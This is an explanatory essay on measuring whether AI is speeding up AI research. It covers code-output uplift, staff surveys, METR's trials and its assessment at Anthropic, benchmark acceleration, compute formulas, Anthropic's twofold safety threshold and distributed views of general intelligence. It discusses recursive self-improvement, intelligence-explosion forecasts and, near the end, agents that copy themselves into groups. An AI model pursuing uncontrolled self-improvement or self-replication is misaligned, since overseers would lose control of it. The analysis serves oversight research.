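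Readers questioned the assumption that researchers use their time well. Kwa reasons that people would not produce so much code unless it was worth producing. But the same figure could also mean that they produce too much, perhaps because working with agents is fun or because colleagues notice the output. Another objection is that much of the code may go into products such as Claude Code, which earn money for Anthropic without directly improving its next model. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because the count includes anyone who merged code in the previous twelve months, whatever the code was for.

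Anthropic could test some of this with little effort. It could ask a model to delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do, then compare how much of each remains.

Even an uplift of 2.8 would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This makes Kwa's estimate easier to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

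### Choosing the next step

Kwa assumes that AI does nothing for the half of research that is not coding, which includes deciding what to try next. Anthropic has some evidence on this half from sessions in early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

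Anthropic chose moments where the human choice had gone badly, so these figures do not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. A second researcher shown the same moments might also have chosen better than the first. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is in a researcher's work. If a quarter of decisions were like the first set and the rest were like the second, a model that won 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second would win 31 percent overall.

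The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same choices. But with 129 moments, each percentage could be off by about eight points by chance, and the judge, a model from the same family, may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents choose their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' task was to raise their score on a fixed measure, which is also the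 kind of work agents did best in tests outside the company.

### What researchers report

A staff survey covers all of a researcher's work, including work that produces no code. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

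METR had found more serious faults in an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research to catastrophic effect, but relied on other evidence.

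Survey respondents have to imagine working without AI, and better wording cannot remove that difficulty. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) checked such guesses against a randomised trial. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

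The developers took 19 percent longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

Because the developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. It was also measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's staff work today. The developers' misperception is more relevant here, since they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their reported fourfold uplift would actually be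 about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate, though the error may have changed since then.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

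METR considers both results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were mostly those where AI would have helped a lot, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

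METR (2026) also tried a method that does not require anyone to give up AI. A language model read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven METR employees in January 2026 and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Dividing these estimates by the time the employees actually spent gave time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest savings usually had more than two agents running at once, a way of working that the first trial's design did little to capture.

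METR treats the results as loose upper limits on uplift because the language model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same sessions. The records also leave out work done without Claude Code. For example, someone who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' work in eight, an overall uplift of 2.5 rather than 4.

### Speed and value

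People can save a lot of time on a task that was not worth much. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one type of error a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic would probably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take one hour each, and half making code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer keeps dividing the day equally. The engineer still writes 4 documents a day, but code changes rise from 0.8 to 4 a day. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of these two numbers.

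| Kind of uplift | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | The old day's work takes 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it | 1.67 |
| In value | The day's work is worth 1.79 before AI and 4 after | 2.24 |
| On new tasks | The new day's work takes 24 hours without AI and 8 with it | 3 |

The uplift in value falls between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks, as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and use their time well. Uplift on old tasks leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts every code change as if it were worth five hours, when the engineer made most of them only because they now take one hour. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it faster.

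Anthropic tried to exclude this kind of work by asking about projects staff would have done anyway. METR suspects that people answering such surveys still think of the tasks they do now.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. For one of those questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

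The value figures may still be too high. Respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and it covers a period when the first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

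### What companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. Some use experiments, such as comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others use ordinary company records, such as those of researchers' time, the number of researchers, compute use and which actions AI systems may take without approval. Records of researchers' time would replace two of the guesses in Kwa's derivation.

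Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because each has weaknesses. For example, they suggest that a rising share of research spending on compute could be a sign of automation, but the share would also rise if people ran larger experiments. The rise would be stronger evidence of automation if the number of researchers were also falling. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how often AI-written code has defects and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

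A company also has to decide what to do when a measure gets high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported several measures of this kind but has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits on automation.

To help estimate the feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much compute they used to train models after 2024, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be evidence on whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle using data from outside the companies.

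The most useful missing figure is how much more research a company gets done with a new model than with the previous one. Nearly all the surveys and trials compare work with AI to work without it, but the strength of the loop depends on the gain from one model to the next. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial to measure this gain. A company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks early. Nobody would have to work without AI, which would avoid the main problem in METR's second trial.

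Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is about 15 percent more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model five points better than the last would have to roughly double research effort to reach it. A trial could detect a change that large fairly easily. Choosing what to count would be harder. Lines of code would have the same problems as Anthropic's figure, so the company would need a measure closer to the goal, such as confirmed savings in training compute.

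A company could much sooner publish the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their money where it helps most, one extra index point raises research effort by roughly this share multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. With a share of 10 percent, each point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent, far below the threshold. With 50 percent, the increase would be 7.5 to 15 percent, and the loop might be close to sustaining itself. OpenAI's hundredfold growth is compatible with either share.

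## What a faster-rising score shows about its cause

No company has published a trial comparing the research its staff do with one model to the research they do with the next. People who argue that AI is speeding up AI research therefore usually point out that new models' scores are rising faster than they used to, and suggest AI assistance as an obvious possible explanation. Researchers can show that scores are rising faster by fitting curves to them, but to show why, they need evidence about how a company works. Anthropic has kept secret most of the evidence that outsiders found there.

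### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) covers four measures of progress. Two are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models submit code.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. A single straight line represents a constant pace. A pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer), allows for a jump and a change of slope. Other curves bend upwards continuously, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data, Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, compared it with the next six months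 of results, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Using one line for reasoning models and another for the rest gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line did best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Models get only five attempts on WeirdML and no outside tools, and developers have not been training them for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

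Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The two shapes suggest different causes. One big advance in training methods would produce a jump and a new slope, while a strengthening feedback loop would produce a curve that kept bending. Epoch AI could not tell which was right. It also notes that "reasoning models" is shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer.

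AI assistance is an unlikely cause of this speed-up, given its timing. Epoch AI separately dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024, when leading models could complete software tasks that took a person a few minutes. The pace of progress had already nearly doubled once while people were doing almost all of the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of a more recent speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied the company from the inside, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took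 no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from the company's records of their scores.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them.

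The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

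The assumptions make such a difference partly because Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated. Suppose one model fails 6 tasks out of 100 and its successor fails 3. The successor could be slightly better or far better, depending on how much harder the three newly solved tasks are than the rest. With so few tasks left at the top, the data provide little evidence of how much harder they are.

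When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading. Whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better figure depends on which explanation is correct, and we can't determine that from the scores alone.

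METR is more tentative about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and says that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff described "signs of life".

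The 80 percent applies to the speed-up as of October 2026, whereas the 1.9 covers a whole year, so multiplying them does not give AI's contribution over that year. AI's share may have been smaller earlier on. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually large gain made by Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, quotes Anthropic's statement that the identifiable gains were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. That statement and the 80 percent can both be right if people started the speed-up and AI then sustained it, but people would still have produced part of the steep stretch in the graph.

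### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

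The redactions make the claim about the cause much harder to check than the claim about the trend. Outsiders can test released models and dispute the shape of the curve, but they have almost nothing with which to test the 80 percent figure. Even publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

A month later, they got more data on the trend. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published scores for the company's models, including three unreleased ones, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the data, gives these AECI scores among others:

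| Model | Date | AECI | Points per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 140.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 169.9 | 1.8 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 | 3.3 |

The last column also shows progress speeding up, as METR found, but it uses public release dates for the first three models and the date Anthropic had the model internally for the last. If staff typically had each released model two months before the public, the final rate would be 2.3 points a month instead of 3.3, and the other two rates would not change. METR could use the date when most employees got access to a model, which outsiders usually don't know.

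### Other ways to get a steeper line

The choice of starting date can change how much progress seems to have sped up, even if the recent data stay the same. Kaplan's figures for pretraining loss are an example. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. It was 0.279 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for the strongest internal model in November. The loss fell about 1.7 times as fast after April as before if the earlier period starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 2.7 times as fast if it starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight months earlier. A slow stretch in the comparison period makes later progress look more like a breakthrough, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow.

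An industry-wide trend can accelerate even when no single company's trend does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth of the leading companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. Similarly, a trend line through the best models, whichever company made them, can steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR avoids this problem by focusing on one company, but that makes it harder to tell whether the company's progress is really accelerating or it is catching up with competitors.

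A larger model can cause a single jump in the score. Mythos Preview seems to have been the first of a new class of Anthropic models, larger than its Opus models. A company that starts training larger models may gain many points at once and then keep improving at its old pace. With only a few models after the jump, a line fitted through all the scores, old and new, would still look steeper.

The best reply to this comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. But the later internal models are too strong for that explanation, and adding recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The table above also supports this reply, since the November model scores 16 points more than Fable 5, which already had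 Mythos Preview's pretraining loss. However, the reply depends on scores that no outsider has reproduced.

*Tuning to benchmarks* would raise scores faster than ability. METR lists this as one way its estimate could be too high. Salvaggio objects that developers train models on the kind of problem tests favour. Customers pay for programming, so a company has good reason to train its models intensively on it even if it doesn't care about the score. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, when impressive scores would have been especially useful. But high scores could also hurt the company, because evidence of very fast progress strengthens the case for restricting it.

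Pretraining loss is useful here because a company cannot improve it with reinforcement learning, which comes later. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, AECI rose by 10.5 points while the loss stayed the same, so all of that gain came from something other than a better pretrained model. In 2026 the loss fell quickly as well, so later tuning cannot explain all of that year's improvement, though it may have added to the rise in AECI.

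How much progress appears to have sped up depends on the measure. 机器之心 reports that a METR analysis from 24 November found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before since early 2026, but that OpenAI's index scores showed no comparable acceleration. Researchers who had only the loss might conclude that OpenAI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Naam's sceptical case rests on the gap between time horizons converted from index scores and the shorter ones in companies' data on their own work. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, so it would undermine the evidence for a speed-up only if it had widened since October 2025. If the old pace was about 16 points a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up adds roughly 14 points a year. At 5 points for each doubling of the time horizon, the gap would have had to grow about sevenfold in a year to account for all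 of the extra progress. That would be a large increase, but nobody has published the data to rule it out, and the conversion between scores and time horizons is one of the things Naam distrusts.

### Training compute and research compute

Besides AI assistance, the most obvious explanation for a faster-rising score is more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Kaplan's paper supports this view. In it, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

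That leaves better algorithms as the main source of progress, but these could have come from people, from AI, or from people with AI and many more chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. It goes into experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, as well as training any single model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80 percent gives AI credit that belongs to research chips. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. Progress then speeds up by

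K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, the extra labour contributes 55 percent of the gain and the extra compute 45 percent. If the two together produced 80 percent of the speed-up, AI's own share was 44 percent (0.55 × 80).

The result depends on Anthropic having obtained that much compute. A company has to buy new chips for research or divert them from other uses, such as serving customers, and it might not be able to get enough. If research compute rose only by the square root of K, labour's part of the gain would be 71 percent and AI's share of the whole speed-up about 57 percent. The figures needed to settle this are not public.

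Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. METR's larger figure is reasonable if the company bought the extra chips only because AI had given its staff more ideas to test. But Tadepalli's smaller figure is the relevant one for whether acceleration can sustain itself, because a laboratory that cannot get more chips loses the part of the gain that came from them.

### From twofold progress to tenfold uplift

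If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the speedup would have to be about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The estimate begins with the growth of effective compute. AI assistance speeds up only the part of that growth that comes from better algorithms. Suppose larger training runs supplied a third of the old growth and better algorithms two thirds. To double total growth while training runs grow as before, algorithms would have to supply five thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times what they did before. If training runs had supplied half of the old growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

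Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour if compute stays on its previous path. For output to be 2.5 times as high, labour must become 2.5² = 6.25 times as productive. Cotra's full range for this productivity multiplier at this stage is four to nine.

The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

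| Assumption | Required uplift |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles, training runs supplied a third of old growth, labour has an exponent of 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Same, but training runs supplied half of old growth | 9 |
| Same as the first row, but labour has an exponent of 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Same as the first row, but progress is 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 |
| Same as the first row, but progress is 3 times as fast | 16 |
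| Same as the first row, but with twice the compute for experiments | 3.1 |
| Same as the first row, but compute for experiments rises as much as labour | 2.5 |

Kaplan says algorithms drove most past growth, which supports the low end of Cotra's range. If training runs had contributed nothing to that growth, the required uplift would be four.

Cotra then raises the estimate because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Six months at 2.5 times the old pace produces fifteen months of normal algorithmic progress, so research is as hard as it would normally have been nine months later. If research effort normally triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, nine months of growth is a factor of about 2.3. The laboratory now needs 2.5 × 2.3, or about 5.7, times its usual effort, which requires an uplift of about 33. After only three months, the required uplift would be about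 14. Cotra gives a rounder, more conservative figure of tenfold and calls it very uncertain.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to living ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since teams waste effort on coordination. The tenfold figure is consistent with informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift from the best internal model at about twelvefold in October. But staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and people in earlier studies overestimated how much AI sped them up.

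Kwa's estimate from code output, a two- to threefold uplift by mid-2026, seems to contradict Cotra's. They may differ because Kwa looked at a slightly earlier period and counted only help with coding. The last row of the table suggests that the estimates could also be compatible if Anthropic's compute for experiments rose as fast as its researchers' productivity. An uplift of 2.5 would then be enough to start a doubling of progress, though sustaining it for long would take more compute and higher productivity.

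An implausibly large estimate of uplift can also be a reason to recheck the assumptions behind it. If a sustained doubling in the pace of progress requires a thirtyfold uplift and nobody at the company reports one, then the pace may not have doubled, or research may have become easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speed-up came from easier progress, for instance from new gains through reinforcement learning.

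### What a speed-up says about the loop

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. METR's findings strongly support the first in Davidson's view, because AI is already better at research than expected and is improving faster. They support an intelligence explosion only moderately. Davidson breaks the loop into three steps and asks what the findings add to each:

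- *Better models bring more research labour.* This step now looks much stronger, since a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in labour.
- *More labour brings more research effort.* A twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute counts against the view that a shortage of chips would stop the loop at once. The shortage could still take effect later.
- *More effort brings better models.* This step looks slightly stronger, because some progress came more easily than expected.

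Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role has to revise their estimate of research productivity further upward. If progress really has doubled and AI didn't supply the labour, each unit of ordinary research must be producing more than people thought, which would also strengthen the self-improvement loop once AI did take over.

The argument about chips is weaker if Tadepalli is right. Davidson assumes that only labour growth has accelerated. If Anthropic also gave its researchers far more compute, the past year is little evidence of how they would have done without the extra compute.

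### A threshold of two

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July has a threshold for such a speed-up. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to compute or other inputs.

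In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

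METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment that week, and Cotra read it as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

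This use of the rule was defensible because the rule allows for expectations, and a company that waited for proof would find out too late. METR's estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 show how long proof might take. But the announcement was based on an expectation, and nobody showed that a quantity had passed two on a particular date.

The rule and METR's assessment also use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the rule refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the average were 16 points a year and the fastest sustained rate were 20, a pace of 32 would be twice the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. To apply the rule, someone has to decide how long a rate must last to count as sustained and when AI's contribution stopped being small.

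Kaplan favours combined measures such as the index partly because they are hard to manipulate. A company can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss. To make its index score look worse, it would have to release a worse product or lie. This is a good argument for a limit on the level of capability, but a weaker one for a limit on the rate of improvement. Without changing any score, a company can move the calculated rate across a threshold of two by choosing a different baseline or a different assumption about how hard the tasks are.

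## General intelligence spread over many systems

METR's estimate of the speed-up covers one company, and most capability scores cover one model. Some researchers think both measures are too narrow. On a pluralist account, general intelligence is spread over many interacting systems rather than being a single quantity that one system has. These systems might improve one another fast enough to accelerate progress even if none of them could do so alone, and a test of any single system would miss this mutual improvement.

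### Services in place of a mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, objects that most writing about an intelligence explosion treats advanced AI as a mind. He looks instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services such as translation or engineering design. A collection of systems that could supply any service people asked for, including the development of new services, would be generally intelligent even if each system had a narrow job. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*.

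In this picture, recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". One program might design networks while another prepares training data and a third tests the results, with people setting the goals. The resulting algorithms go into the next version of every program, and no program has to rewrite itself. A translation program would gain nothing from AI development skills. A self-driving car benefits more from a central process that learns from the millions of miles all the cars drive each day than from its own trips alone. Drexler concludes that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than these separate tools, and that developers would not need one to reach an intelligence explosion.

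*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* replies that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Today one model can translate, write code and propose experiments. An update to the report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* and written after large language models arrived, still claims that self-transforming agents have no natural role in the loop.

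The claim about the loop has held up better than the picture of narrow specialists. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code, but it does not rewrite its own weights between versions. The company trains each new model using data, tests, chips and the judgement of its staff.

### Local growth or shared growth

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether improvement would be concentrated in one project or spread over many, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could overtake the rest of the world, because a self-improving program uses its gains to improve itself further. Hanson expected many useful innovations, most of them small. He thought any project would get most of its tools from others, and that a leading project would usually gain more by trading than by working alone.

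They disagreed less about how fast growth could become than about where it would happen. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years when most people farmed, and about every fifteen years after industrialisation. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to a few months. Hanson took this possibility seriously, but expected growth to spread across an economy rather than stay inside one machine.

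Hanson also doubted that "intelligence" names one thing a project could improve. In a 2011 parody, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined people who discover a general theory of "betterness" and use it to make everything better, including their ability to make things better. People can use one word for thousands of separate skills even if no single method would improve them all.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs might have trouble using what the others had learned. He also thought a few deep insights could matter more than many small ones, as the modest biological differences between chimpanzees and humans seem to have done.

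There is now some evidence on both points. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the efficiency gains they measured, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights can dominate. But both changes spread through the industry after researchers published them, so even a large insight may not keep growth local. In the NanoGPT speedrun, too, borrowed ideas took far less work than original ones. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, which suggests that the company expects its ideas to be useful elsewhere. Secrecy can make growth more local by keeping such ideas from spreading.

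### General intelligence as a patchwork

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of AI agents could become generally intelligent before any of its members did, and calls such a group a *patchwork AGI*.

In one example, a group of AI agents produces a financial report. One agent plans the work and has a second find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the calculations, and the first combines the results. The group can analyse a company's finances even if no member could do so alone. Businesses would have a reason to build such groups because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so they send each task to a suitable, cheaper specialist.

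The change might come gradually as agents and connections accumulate, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for dividing up the work. In the sudden case, the group could gain new abilities even though every model's benchmark scores stayed the same.

The example does not show that a group of systems will reach general intelligence before a single model does. Current models can search, read filings and run code, so dividing the work on a financial report among several models may save money without adding an ability. Tomašev and colleagues also cite software time horizons below three hours as a sign that individual models have uneven abilities, but the best models' time horizons have since reached about a working week. The more tasks a single model can do, the less it needs other systems to do the rest.

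In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further and argue that the picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They expect an explosion that is "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. In their account, earlier explosions of intelligence came from new forms of organisation, not better brains. Language let people build on what others had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy.

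Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence through mixed groups of people and agents, with intelligence growing "like a city". An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part, and combine their results. A copy that got stuck could start its own group.

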